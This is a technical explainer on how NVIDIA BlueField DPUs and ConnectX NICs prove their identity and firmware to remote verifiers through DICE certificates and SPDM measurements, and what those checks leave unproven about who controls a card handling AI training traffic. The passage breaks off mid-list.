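# DICE identities and SPDM measurements on NVIDIA BlueField DPUs and ConnectX NICs

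## The cards, the parties and the question a verifier asks

A network interface card (NIC) connects a server to a network. The chip company NVIDIA sells NICs called ConnectX. It also sells BlueField, a larger kind of network card with its own Arm processor, memory and operating system, which it calls a data processing unit (DPU). Recent cards of both families support remote attestation, in which a verifier elsewhere asks the card for evidence about itself. The card returns certificates and signed hashes of its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. The verifier can then check that the chip is genuine and that its firmware is what it should be. NVIDIA's guide to the procedure, *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, covers the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9, the BlueField-3 and one switch chip.

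These cards are of interest partly because of their role in AI training. A large model trains on many servers, and the graphics processors (GPUs) in those servers constantly exchange intermediate results, chiefly gradients, the corrections that each training step makes to the model's weights. Between servers, that data crosses a network card. With GPUDirect RDMA, the card reads and writes GPU memory directly, which NVIDIA says removes the server's main processor entirely from GPU-to-GPU communication across the network. All of this data therefore passes through the network card, but never through monitoring software on the main processor.

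### Inside the cards

A ConnectX card is the simpler of the two. Its main part is a network engine, which combines hardware that moves packets with small embedded processor cores that run NVIDIA's firmware. NVIDIA uses "Ncore" in its glossary for both the main firmware and the cores that run it.

A BlueField-3 contains the same kind of engine. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Interfaces*, its chip combines a ConnectX-7 network adapter, 8 or 16 Arm cores and a switch for PCI Express, the bus that links cards to the rest of a server. The board also carries 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, flash storage and a 128-gigabyte solid-state drive. NVIDIA's pages differ on whether the flash or the drive holds the Arm operating system, but both are writable. The card ships with Ubuntu, a common version of Linux, and has a USB connector for loading operating system images. NVIDIA calls it a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer".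 The card's Arm-side software is the full stack on the Arm cores, from boot firmware through Linux to containers and network services.

Two more processors matter to attestation. The Platform Security Controller (PSC) is a security processor inside the chip that measures firmware and signs the evidence. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a separate small computer on the board that administrators use to manage the card out of band, over a management connection outside the workload's network. The card also has a Data Path Accelerator, which NVIDIA describes as a programmable packet processor with 16 cores of its own. It gets less attention than the Arm cores, but it can also run code close to the traffic.

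### What each part can do to training traffic

On both ConnectX and BlueField cards, every packet that enters or leaves the server through the card passes through the network engine. With GPUDirect RDMA, the engine can also access GPU memory. Hostile firmware on the engine could copy, alter, delay or drop whatever the endpoints send unencrypted.

A BlueField's operating mode determines how much its Arm cores control. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes NIC mode, DPU mode and a stricter variant of DPU mode called Zero Trust. In NIC mode, the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive and the card behaves like a ConnectX adapter. In DPU mode, the Arm-side software owns the network resources and controls the embedded switch, the hardware that directs packets.

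In DPU mode, packets start on what NVIDIA calls the slow path, through a virtual switch program on the Arm cores. That program can inspect the first packet of a new flow and write a rule into the embedded switch, after which the remaining packets take the fast path and bypass the Arm cores. When the card starts up, the server has no network access until the virtual switch has loaded its first rules.

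The Linux system on the Arm processor could still interfere with a training run, even though most bulk traffic may never reach that processor. Judging from the design, software that writes the switch rules could keep a chosen flow on the slow path and read or rewrite every packet in it. It could also drop the flow or send it somewhere else. The card runs at up to 400 gigabits per second, and 16 Arm cores probably could not inspect all of that traffic without a visible slowdown, so selective interference seems the more realistic worry.

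It is harder to say how often the Arm cores are active in training clusters. NVIDIA sells one version of the BlueField-3, the SuperNIC, specifically for traffic between GPU servers, and it ships in NIC mode. The version sold as a DPU ships in DPU mode. But an administrator can switch either card to the other mode with a configuration command and a reset, so the product name doesn't show which mode a card is in.

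The BMC does not carry training traffic, but it can shut the DPU down, restart it and push a boot stream into the chip, so whoever controls the BMC has a way to change what the Arm cores run. The PSC also carries no packets, as far as NVIDIA's descriptions go. A compromised PSC would be dangerous because its signatures could no longer be trusted.

If the programs at the two ends encrypt and authenticate their data before the card receives it, the network engine and the Arm-side software handle only ciphertext. They can still drop or delay packets and see addresses, sizes and timing, but they cannot read the gradients, and the receiver will detect any change to the data. BlueField-3 can also perform IPsec and TLS encryption on the card itself. In what NVIDIA calls "host-unaware" setups, the card encrypts traffic without the server's involvement. Encryption on the card protects data on the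 cable but not from the card, which receives the plaintext.

Encrypting traffic at the endpoints only partly protects against an untrusted card. A card with direct access to GPU memory might read a buffer before the GPU has encrypted it, unless the server restricts which memory the card can reach.

### Who is checking whom

NVIDIA designs the chip, writes its firmware and vouches for its identity. The operator is the cloud or data-center company that owns the machines and administers the DPUs. A tenant rents servers from the operator and trains a model on them. An outside inspector, such as a regulator or an auditor, wants to check a claim about a cluster it neither owns nor rents, for instance that no hidden software on the network cards is copying data out of a training run.

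The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the standards of the Internet, has a vocabulary for such situations. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define these roles among others:

- The attester produces evidence about itself. Here that is the card.
- The verifier appraises the evidence under some policy and issues a result.
- The relying party acts on the result, for example by releasing a model's weights to a machine or by withholding them.
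- The endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign correctly.
- The reference value provider, again typically the manufacturer, supplies the values against which the verifier compares the evidence.

In its guide, NVIDIA takes the roles of endorser and reference value provider for its networking products. It leaves the verifier's role open and says it wants to make custom verifiers possible. A tenant can therefore write its own verifier and act on the result itself, making it both verifier and relying party. It can also accept a result from a verifier that the operator runs, but then it is trusting the operator, and the cryptography on the card adds rather little. Birkholz and colleagues speak of systems in a good state "for some value of "good"", and the verifier's owner defines "good" by writing the policy.

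The requirements for attesting server components were mostly written for a different verifier, a server operator that suspects its supply chain. NVIDIA says that its attestation follows guidelines from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware. The group's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) starts with a cloud provider that fills its servers with parts from many suppliers. The provider cannot tell from a purchase contract whether a network adapter still contains the firmware that its maker installed, or whether a memory controller has received the latest security patch, so it queries the parts.

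Zero Trust mode also favors the operator. It stops the server's administrator from flashing the card's firmware, reading its hardware counters or taking ownership of its ports, and gives full control to the data-center administrator, who works through the Arm cores or the BMC. This is sensible protection for an operator whose tenant might be hostile or whose tenant's server might be compromised.

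A tenant or an inspector who distrusts the operator wants to use the same machinery to check the operator, but is in a weaker position because the operator chooses the Arm operating system, runs the BMC that relays the evidence, and has the card in its building. Birkholz and colleagues warn that physical possession of a device enables a number of attacks, so a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises and distrust the same model in someone else's hands. They also note that the owner of a device must often be unable to alter its attesting parts or extract their keys, since the owner could otherwise forge the evidence. An inspector of somebody else's data center can rely on the evidence only if that condition holds.

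### Hashes, signatures, chains, roots and nonces

A hash is a short number computed from data of any length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. If one bit of the input changes, the hash is completely different, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input with the same SHA-256 hash. A verifier cannot tell from a hash what the code does, so it can only compare the hash with one it already has. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines a measurement as a cryptographic hash, or an equivalent, of code or data.

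A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that message. If the private key never leaves a chip, a valid signature shows that the message came from that chip, but not that the message is true.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. The verifier checks a card's certificate with the public key of its issuer, then checks the issuer's certificate with the key of the next issuer up, and so on until it reaches a certificate it already holds and trusts. This sequence is called a certificate chain, and for a card that NVIDIA endorses, it leads back to NVIDIA. A valid chain doesn't show who owns the card. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants only the laptops it owns on its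 network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer.

Verification starts from the root of trust, the hardware and first code that the verifier assumes behave correctly. Birkholz and colleagues mostly reserve the term for components about which the device generates no evidence, so an endorser has to vouch for them. The Open Compute Project requires each attesting device to have a root of trust in hardware that nobody can alter. An outsider who accepts such a root still relies on the manufacturer's word.

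A nonce is a random number that the verifier sends with its request. The card includes the nonce in the data it signs, so a recording of an earlier answer will fail the check. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, the verifier learns that the signature is newer than the nonce, but it cannot tell how long before signing the card took the measurement. For example, a card may hash its firmware at boot, store the result and sign it three weeks later.

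### Secure boot and measured boot

People often confuse secure boot and measured boot, which both deal with the code a device runs when it starts. In secure boot, the device checks the signature on each piece of code before running it and refuses any code not signed with an accepted key. Measured boot doesn't block any code. The device hashes each piece before running it and keeps the hash as a record of what ran.

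Secure boot blocks unsigned code, but on its own it doesn't give a remote verifier a record of which signed version started. An old version with a known security hole may still have a valid signature, and anyone who holds an accepted signing key can sign anything. Measured boot allows hostile code to run, but it records the code's hash, where a verifier can find it. The Open Compute Project asks that devices both run only signed firmware and answer requests for signed measurements.

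In measured boot, each stage measures the next. In the standard example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel. The evidence then contains one set of claims about the bootloader and another about the kernel. The kernel could also measure an application, which would add a third set. If the bootloader did not measure the kernel, the claims would cover only the bootloader, but the signature on the evidence would still be valid.

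The Open Compute Project's specification requires the root of trust to measure at least the lowest layer of firmware and the device's initial security-relevant data. Further layers of firmware then measure the ones that follow. The specification does not cover the detailed hardware, software and firmware content of an attesting device. It was written for network adapters, storage controllers and solid-state drives, whose measurable content is mostly firmware. It leaves manufacturers to decide whether the record should include a complete Linux system on a network card.

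### DICE and SPDM

These cards get their identity from the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a method that the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, specified for devices without access to a separate security chip. DICE combines a secret unique to the chip with a measurement of the first code that runs after the engine itself. If malware replaces that code, the result changes, and the malware cannot obtain the original value. A device's keys can therefore depend on both the chip and the code it booted. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a card of this type, which has some certificates from manufacture and generates others each time it boots.

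The cards hand over the evidence using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a protocol from DMTF, a non-profit association of companies that writes standards for managing computer systems. DMTF's *SPDM Specification* defines the messages by which one component authenticates another and obtains its measurements over many kinds of connection, and it lists three NVIDIA employees among its contributors. DMTF (2026) announced that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had adopted the SPDM specifications as ISO/IEC 25706:2026. NVIDIA's guide names version 1.1 of the protocol, from July 2020, whereas version 1.4 appeared in May 2025. A remote verifier can obtain the evidence without being plugged into the server. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* explains how the BMC on a BlueField makes the evidence available through Redfish, a web interface for managing hardware.

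### What a matching result leaves open

NVIDIA's descriptions of attestation can be read broadly. The first version of its guide (NVIDIA, 2023) offered assurance that the device "has the proper software running on it". Version 5.0, which NVIDIA's *Document Revision History* dates to March 4, 2026, refers to "the expected software and/or firmware". On a ConnectX card, the difference between software and firmware hardly matters, because NVIDIA's firmware is practically all the software there is. It matters a lot on a BlueField, where the operator usually installs the Linux system, may have built it in-house, and can change it at any time. If the operator built the image, NVIDIA has presumably never seen it and cannot have published a reference value for it.

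If a genuine BlueField returns a valid signature with the right nonce, and the signed hashes match NVIDIA's reference values, what does the verifier know about the software on the card's Arm cores?

Birkholz and colleagues call the part of a device that takes measurements and signs them the attesting environment, and the part that it measures the target environment. On a BlueField, the PSC is an attesting environment, and NVIDIA's firmware is one of its targets. The verifier gets information about the Linux system only if that system is also a target. Either the PSC must measure it directly, or a layer that the PSC has measured must measure it, with the result included in the signed evidence. If neither happens, an operator could replace the whole Linux system and the verifier would still receive the same matching hashes.

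## Checking which chip is answering

Before relying on any firmware hash, a verifier has to establish that a genuine NVIDIA chip is answering, and which one. The card supplies the certificates for this, often through a BMC that the operator runs. The verifier can tolerate an untrusted relay because it can withhold certificates or substitute those of another genuine card, but cannot forge them. What the certificates establish depends on how the card makes the keys in them.

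### How DICE derives a key

The Trusted Computing Group calls the chip's secret, which the manufacturer places in the chip, the unique device secret (UDS). It must be statistically unique, and only the engine may read it. NVIDIA calls the first code to run after the engine the "first mutable code". This might be a bootloader. The Trusted Computing Group used that term too, but now says "first measured code", because on some chips the code is in read-only memory and can't be changed.

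At every reset, the engine performs four steps:

1. It hashes the first code. A manufacturer may include hardware state and configuration data in this measurement.
2. It combines the hash with the device secret in a one-way function. The result is the compound device identifier (CDI), which is itself a secret.
3. It blocks further access to the device secret and erases any trace of it from memory.
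4. It starts the first code and passes it the CDI.

The manufacturer chooses the function in step 2, and the Trusted Computing Group gives two examples. FMC stands for the first code, H for a hash function, and || for joining two strings end to end:

```
CDI = H( UDS || H(FMC) )
CDI = HMAC( UDS, H(FMC) )
```

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. Here it uses the device secret as its key, which protects the secret better than the plain hash does. With either formula, someone who knows the CDI and the code cannot work out the device secret. Malware that replaces the first code therefore cannot recover the secret from its own CDI, and it cannot read the secret directly because the engine has already locked it away. Without the secret, it cannot obtain the original CDI.

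The chip can seed a key generator with a CDI, and the same CDI always produces the same key pair. In Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, a set of conventions for implementing the method, each later layer repeats the procedure with its own CDI in place of the device secret. It hashes the code it is about to start, mixes that hash with its CDI, and passes the result to the next layer. It can also sign a certificate for the next layer's public key that includes the hash of that layer's code, called the firmware identifier (FWID).

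### A toy example

Suppose a chip's device secret is 57 and its first code is the four bytes 10, 20, 30 and 40. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 101. To hash the code, we start at 0 and, for each byte, multiply the total by 7 and add the byte. The CDI is the cube of the secret plus the hash. The public key is 2 raised to the power of the CDI. A second layer has code with a hash of 25 and uses the same formulas, with the first CDI in place of the device secret.

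| | Original | One byte changed | Original code, another chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device secret | 57 | 57 | 58 |
| First code | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 21, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Hash of first code | 14 | 63 | 14 |
| First CDI | 68 | 92 | 53 |
| First public key | 52 | 58 | 93 |
| Hash of second layer | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Second CDI | 94 | 56 | 54 |
| Second public key | 30 | 37 | 85 |

Changing one byte of the first layer's code changes the first and second keys, even if the second layer's code stays the same. Another chip with identical code gets different keys at every layer. These numbers are too small to be secure, since anyone could try all 101 possible secrets. A real device secret has to be long enough that nobody can guess it, and the Trusted Computing Group points out that no key derived from the secret can be stronger than the secret.

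### Leaks, updates and the maker's knowledge

A firmware patch gives the device new keys. Electronic Design's *Establishing Unique Identity and Security for Cost-Sensitive Embedded Products* presents this as a way to recover from a leak, because patching the vulnerable code automatically replaces the secret it disclosed. However, the Trusted Computing Group warns that a device that leaks the CDI of authorized code may be open to impersonation. Even after the patch, anyone with the old CDI can still pose as the device running its old firmware, so the verifier has to reject the old version's FWID.

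DICE also does not measure its own engine. The Trusted Computing Group permits engines that the manufacturer can update through a secure process, and such an update normally leaves the CDI unchanged, so a verifier would see the same keys before and after. Depending on how the manufacturer provisions the device secret, the manufacturer or the owner may also know it, and anyone with both the secret and a copy of the firmware could in principle recompute the device's keys. NVIDIA's certificate descriptions do not cover either point for its network cards, so a verifier has to trust NVIDIA on both.

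The group has a stricter rule for debugging. While a chip's debug port or mode is enabled, any attempt to read the device secret must fail or return an unrelated value such as zeros. A chip that starts with debugging enabled therefore cannot derive its usual keys. But software may also enable debugging after the engine has finished, when the chip already has its keys.

### The BlueField-3 chain

If every key changed with every patch, a factory could not certify a card permanently. The Trusted Computing Group mentions that a manufacturer can avoid this by putting the first measured code in read-only memory or one-time fuses, so that the identity derived from it stays the same. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project describes such a design in Caliptra, a root of trust for data-center chips. Caliptra's read-only code holds the device's identity key, and the keys that change with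 firmware are in the layers above it.

The BlueField-3 seems to follow the same pattern. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six certificates, numbered L1 to L6:

- **L1 to L3** ship inside the BlueField-3 image.
- **L4** comes from production, where NVIDIA stores it in write-protected memory.
- **L5 and L6** are new at each boot. The hardware root of trust and what NVIDIA calls "secure privileged code" generate them and keep them in volatile memory.

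L6 is the leaf, the last certificate in the chain, and its private key signs the card's measurements.

NVIDIA does not explain what L1, L2 and L3 stand for on this card, but its *TPM Certificates* describes them for a related product, a switch tray with a trusted platform module (TPM), which is a separate security chip. In that product's chain, L1 is NVIDIA's root certificate authority, L2 is an intermediate authority for that kind of device, and L3 belongs to the facility that provisions the devices. The BlueField-3 probably has a similar arrangement. Its L1 to L3 certificates travel in an image that many cards share, so L4 should be the first certificate specific to one card.

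L4 must also contain the stable device key, since a certificate written once, in production, is useful only while its key stays the same. If NVIDIA follows the DICE derivation, a firmware update changes the keys in L5 and L6, but a reboot with the same firmware reproduces them. NVIDIA does not publish the derivation, so a verifier that must recognize a particular card later should record the public key in L4, not the one in L6.

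### What the FWIDs cover

Each certificate made at boot contains one FWID. NVIDIA defines FWID-0, in L5, as a SHA-384 hash of the hardware configuration and the first mutable firmware code. FWID-1, in L6, is a SHA-384 hash of the "runtime firmware code".

"Hardware configuration" probably means settings fixed in the chip or on the board. For the older ConnectX-7, NVIDIA's *ConnectX-7 Measurements* lists security parameters from fuses and straps (electrical settings that a chip reads at startup) and, as a separate item, the first mutable code. FWID-0 presumably combines these two kinds of item.

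"Runtime firmware" is vaguer. It could mean the firmware of the PSC, the network engine, or both, and NVIDIA does not specify which. A verifier cannot find out by comparing FWID-1 with the separate firmware hashes in a card's measurements. On the ConnectX-8, for example, those hashes use SHA-512, so they would differ from FWID-1 even if the code were identical. The definition does not suggest that FWID-1 covers the Linux system on a BlueField's Arm cores, and the measurement list is better evidence on that question.

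The FWIDs are valuable because, in a DICE chain, each layer signs the next layer's FWID into a certificate before that layer starts. If NVIDIA's chips work this way, modified runtime firmware could use the L6 key to sign a false list of measurements, but it could not falsify FWID-1, because the layer below would already have hashed the firmware. An attacker who exploits a bug in genuine firmware after startup is harder to detect, since the FWID stays correct and the attacker may be able to use the firmware's key.

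Checking FWID-0 is as important as checking FWID-1. An attacker who stole the L5 key from an old, vulnerable version of the first mutable code could probably use it to sign a new L6 certificate with any FWID-1. The L5 certificate would still contain the old version's FWID-0, so a verifier could stop the attack by rejecting that value.

### How the ConnectX chains differ

The ConnectX chains have the same general structure, but the one in NVIDIA's *ConnectX7 Certificates* has one more certificate, making L7 the leaf. L1 to L3 again come from the image and L4 from production. L5, L6 and L7 carry FWID-0, FWID-1 and FWID-2 respectively. NVIDIA describes both FWID-1 and FWID-2 as "runtime firmware code". The card presumably loads its runtime firmware in two stages and hashes each one, but a verifier cannot tell from this description where the first stage ends and the second begins.

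The newer ConnectX-8 has a shorter chain. According to NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Certificates*, its leaf is L6 and it has only two FWIDs, which are defined the same way as on the BlueField-3. The ConnectX-9 also has an L6 leaf and two FWIDs, but NVIDIA gives a different identifier for the certificate field that contains the FWID.

| Card | Made in production | Made at boot | Leaf | FWIDs | Identifier of the FWID field |
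|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueField-3 | L4 | L5, L6 | L6 | 2 | 2.23.133.5.4.1 |
| ConnectX-7 | L4 | L5, L6, L7 | L7 | 3 | 2.23.133.5.4.1 |
| ConnectX-8 | L4 | L5, L6 | L6 | 2 | 2.23.133.5.4.1 |
| ConnectX-9 | L4 | L5, L6 | L6 | 2 | 2.23.133.5.4.1.1 |

A verifier should therefore not assume a fixed chain length. Software written for the ConnectX-8 that takes the sixth certificate as the leaf would pick the wrong key on a ConnectX-7, and every signature on the ConnectX-7's measurements would appear invalid.

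### An identifier with two meanings

Certificates use the X.509 format, which lets an issuer add fields called extensions. Each extension has an object identifier, a dotted number that software uses to determine how to read the field. The Trusted Computing Group assigns all identifiers that begin with 2.23.133.

On the BlueField-3, ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8, the FWID is under the OID 2.23.133.5.4.1. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG OID Registry* (2024) assigns that OID to a different structure, TcbInfo, which holds evidence about a whole DICE layer. NVIDIA acknowledges the mismatch and says that the card follows an older document, version 1.0, revision 0.93 of *Implicit Identity Based Device Attestation*, which NVIDIA describes as a draft. The Trusted Computing Group lists this revision as a reference, last updated in March 2018, and still offers it as the latest version.

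The group put its later work into a separate specification, which the registry cites for the meaning of TcbInfo. A new version of that specification, the Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), was open for public review in July 2026. Developers who start from the current standards will naturally write their parsers for TcbInfo. In OpenTitan, an open-source project for security chips, comments in the certificate-parsing code cite the newer architecture for this identifier. Such a parser may fail on a genuine NVIDIA certificate.

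If the parser stops with an error, the verifier wrongly rejects a good card, and somebody will notice. Skipping the field is worse, because the certificate chain still passes and the verifier accepts the card without checking its firmware hash.

The ConnectX-9 could cause the same failure in another way. NVIDIA gives the identifier as 2.23.133.5.4.1.1 and does not mention the older document. The 2024 registry has no entry for that longer number, and software that searches only for the shorter one would find no FWID. A verifier's parsing rules should therefore depend on the card model and be tested on certificates from a real card, and the verifier should treat a missing FWID as a failed check.

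### The checks in order

The verifier starts with the certificate chain, which the card returns in full in response to one SPDM request. The chain includes a copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, but the verifier can't trust that copy because anyone can create a root certificate with NVIDIA's name on it. The verifier needs its own copy from a source that the operator doesn't control.

NVIDIA describes its NVIDIA Device Identity Services (NDIS) as a publicly accessible web endpoint for the certificates used in attestation. The main page has root certificates to download for the BlueField-3 and ConnectX-7, but does not mention the ConnectX-8 or ConnectX-9. For some products, NVIDIA also publishes fingerprints, which are hashes of whole certificates. *NDIS Platform Root Certificate*, for example, lists SHA-256 fingerprints for a root and for the intermediate certificates of NVIDIA's switch trays.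 Starting from the right root, the verifier checks the signature on each certificate down to the leaf. It should also confirm that the intermediate certificates belong to the expected product, since another kind of NVIDIA device might chain to the same root.

If NVIDIA learns that someone has extracted a card's key, or that a signing key at a factory has leaked, it has to revoke the affected certificates, which would otherwise still pass every signature check. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the status of device identity certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The verifier sends a certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In NVIDIA's example, from September 2024, the answer is valid for one day.

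The example uses certificates for the GH100, a GPU chip, and the documentation does not state whether the service covers network cards and DPUs. A verifier may therefore receive "unknown" for a good BlueField, so its policy has to cover that case. Treating "unknown" as "good" would make the check pointless. The service can apply only to certificates that NVIDIA issued, which are L4 and those above it. The card itself generates L5 and L6 at boot, so a verifier has to reject a bad firmware version by refusing its FWID.

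NVIDIA's sample command is also unsuitable against a hostile operator. It turns off verification of the response and sends no nonce, so it would not detect a forged or old response. NVIDIA's GPU verifier checks more. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier's results show whether the OCSP response has a valid signature from a trusted responder, whether the returned nonce matches the one sent, and whether the FWID in the certificate matches the GPU's attestation report.

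The FWIDs are the third thing to check, and a network card allows a similar comparison. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* and *ConnectX-9 Measurements* both list FWID-0 and FWID-1 among the card's measurements, at indices 15 and 16, and say that they should equal the values in L5 and L6. NVIDIA also publishes reference values for both entries. If the two copies differ, the one in the certificate is more trustworthy, assuming the layer below issued it. Checking FWIDs is harder on older cards because NVIDIA provides reference FWIDs for the ConnectX-7 only on request, and its description of the BlueField-3 chain mentions none.

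The last check is that the card holds the leaf certificate's private key. Anyone who has queried a card can keep a copy of its certificate chain and present it later, so the verifier has to see a signature by that key over data that includes a nonce the verifier chose. In practice this is the signature on the measurements.

In its release notes for an early ConnectX-7 firmware version, 28.33.4030, NVIDIA said that the card could return its certificates over SPDM but did not yet support challenges or measurement requests, which would have required it to sign a response. A verifier could have validated the whole certificate chain without learning whether the card held the corresponding private key. According to the same notes, attestation works only on secure NICs with production certificates installed, so a failed query does not necessarily mean that a card is counterfeit.

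### Certificates from the operator or a tenant

SPDM gives a device several numbered slots for certificate chains. NVIDIA's chain occupies slot 0, and on all four cards customers can install their own chains in other slots. NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) covers separate security chips that protect other components, and these chips accept no certificates from outside NVIDIA. A BlueField has such a chip for its BMC, with its own certificate chain, so the verifier must make sure it requested the DPU's chain.

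The Open Compute Project draft, which lists an NVIDIA employee among its contributors, explains why an operator might want to certify cards itself. An operator with equipment from many suppliers can then check all of it against a single root. The operator is also less exposed if a supplier's signing keys leak, because it needed to trust the supplier only when it issued its own certificates.

Before such a certificate can be issued, the card has to send a public key in a signing request. The Open Compute Project points out that only the new key signs SPDM's standard request, so the operator cannot tell which device the key came from. In the draft, the card solves this by also signing the request, together with a nonce, with a key that an existing certificate chain already certifies. For an NVIDIA card, that could presumably be the chain in slot 0.

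A tenant might also use a slot. In the Open Compute Project's example, a tenant certifies a key that depends on the first mutable code and the owner's configuration. If the operator changes either, the device derives a different key and the tenant's certificate no longer matches. The certificate becomes usable again if the operator restores the old state, so a tenant who wants to revoke it permanently needs a separate revocation list.

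How much of this works on a BlueField-3 depends on which key a customer may certify, which NVIDIA's description does not specify. A certificate for the stable key would identify the chip whatever firmware it runs, while one for a boot-time key would also tie the chip to particular firmware. Either way, an outside inspector should ask for slot 0, because a chain that ends at the operator's root shows only that the operator vouches for the card.

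### BlueField-2 and its "RIoT core"

Older documentation describes a different arrangement on the BlueField-2, where a boot stage called BL2R, or the "RIoT core", calculated the attestation measurements. NVIDIA's *Upgrading Boot Software* places BL2R between BL1, the first boot stage, stored in the chip's read-only memory, and BL2, the next stage of the Arm boot firmware. BL1 loaded BL2R, and BL2R then read BL2 and its certificate.

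NVIDIA still includes BL2R in its standard boot file but marks it as relevant only to BlueField-2 devices. BL2R's presence in the file therefore doesn't show that a BlueField-3 measures its Arm boot firmware this way. On the BlueField-3, the PSC takes the measurements, and only its own measurement list can show what they cover.

### Location, owner and administrator

A card that passes every check is a genuine NVIDIA product with a known device key and, if reference values are available, known FWIDs. The NVIDIA chain, as the company describes it, does not give the card's location, so an operator could forward the verifier's request to a genuine BlueField in another rack or country, and that card would sign the nonce correctly.

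The chain also doesn't identify the card's owner, since a card sold second-hand keeps the L4 it received in production. A verifier also can't learn who administers the card, meaning who holds the BMC password, who chose the operating mode and who installed the software on the Arm cores. A valid chain therefore doesn't show whether a BlueField belongs to a careful cloud provider or to someone copying a tenant's gradients.

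An inspector can narrow the gap by visiting the site and recording the L4 public key of each card in its server. A later answer under the same key shows that the same chip is still in use somewhere, but not that it is still in that server or that the server's training traffic passes through it.

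## Collecting signed measurements from the right card

The verifier gets a public key from the certificate chain. It then uses a signed list of measurements to check whether the card holds the matching private key and which firmware the card is running.

SPDM runs inside the machine, between a requester and a responder, so a remote verifier doesn't normally exchange SPDM messages with the card itself. On a BlueField, the BMC is the requester and the PSC is the responder, and the verifier talks only to the BMC. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* describes the same arrangement on a switch tray, where the BMC gathers the measurements in a step that the external verifier cannot see. The verifier must infer from the bytes it receives what the BMC requested and what the card replied.

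### The SPDM messages

NVIDIA's cards support eight SPDM commands, according to NVIDIA's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025). A full exchange uses seven of them:

1. With GET_VERSION, the requester learns which versions of SPDM the card supports. This request also clears whatever the two sides agreed on earlier.
2. With GET_CAPABILITIES, it learns which optional features the card has. NVIDIA lists three: returning certificates, answering challenges and signing measurements.
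3. With NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the two sides choose their cryptography. NVIDIA lists one hash function, SHA-384, and one signature algorithm, ECDSA on the P-384 elliptic curve.
4. With GET_DIGESTS, the requester gets one hash for each certificate chain on the card. If it already has a chain with that hash, it can skip the next step.
5. With GET_CERTIFICATE, it downloads the chain from a numbered slot, in pieces if necessary. In an example from DMTF, a chain of 2,560 bytes arrives as one piece of 2,048 bytes and another of 512.
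6. With CHALLENGE, it sends a 32-byte nonce, and the card signs the conversation so far.
7. With GET_MEASUREMENTS, it requests one measurement or all of them, with or without a signature. A request for a signature includes another 32-byte nonce.

The messages travel over the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which the parts of a computer use to exchange management data. NVIDIA's *SPDM over MCTP DSP0275 1.0* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3 as supporting it.

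The eighth command, RESPOND_IF_READY, is for a card that needs more time. The card returns a "not ready" error with a waiting time and a token, and the requester uses the token to ask again later. ConnectX-7 firmware 28.33.4030 misused this error. NVIDIA warned that the firmware could not yet sign a response and would answer CHALLENGE and GET_MEASUREMENTS with "not ready". A requester without a retry limit could have kept asking forever. Software that collects measurements therefore needs such a limit, and should treat a card that never becomes ready as having supplied no evidence.

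### What the signature covers

SPDM has one signature for challenges and another for measurements, and they cover different parts of the conversation:

| Messages | Challenge signature | Measurement signature, SPDM 1.1 | Measurement signature, SPDM 1.2 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES, NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | Yes | No | Yes |
| GET_DIGESTS, GET_CERTIFICATE | Yes | No | No |
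| CHALLENGE | Yes | No | No |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | No | Yes | Yes |

In every version, the requester can send several GET_MEASUREMENTS requests and ask for a signature only in the last one. That signature covers every request and response in the series. Any other kind of message in between restarts the series, so the signature won't cover the earlier responses.

NVIDIA's cards use SPDM 1.1, in which the measurement signature doesn't cover the negotiation. Someone between the requester and the card could therefore tamper with the choice of algorithms, and the measurement signature would not reveal it. Version 1.2 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, released in December 2021, adds the negotiation messages to the signed data. It also adds a fixed text, "measurements signing", so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as a measurement signature.

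In version 1.1, a requester can close the gap by first completing a successful CHALLENGE, as DMTF recommends. This doesn't help a remote verifier checking a BlueField, because NVIDIA's Redfish procedure passes on only the measurement messages. The BMC may well have challenged the card, but the verifier doesn't receive the result.

The loss is probably small on these cards. They offer only one hash function for signing and one signature algorithm, so an attacker can't select a weaker one, and the verifier can refuse anything else. The certificates also don't need the extra protection, because each has its issuer's signature and the measurement signature is valid only under the key in the genuine leaf certificate.

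The requester and the card each contribute a random number, called a nonce, to a signed answer. The requester can use its nonce to detect a replay of an earlier answer, and the card's nonce prevents the requester from choosing everything the card signs.

Even with a fresh nonce, the hashes may be old. SPDM has a separate capability for devices that can take new measurements on request, and NVIDIA does not list it for its cards. Without this capability, a requester has to reset the device to get new measurements, so the verifier should assume that the values date from the card's last boot.

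### Two targets on one BlueField

The BMC on a BlueField offers two attestation targets with similar names, which NVIDIA describes as follows:

- **Bluefield_DPU_IRoT** is the PSC. It stores measurements "related to the Arm and NIC components".
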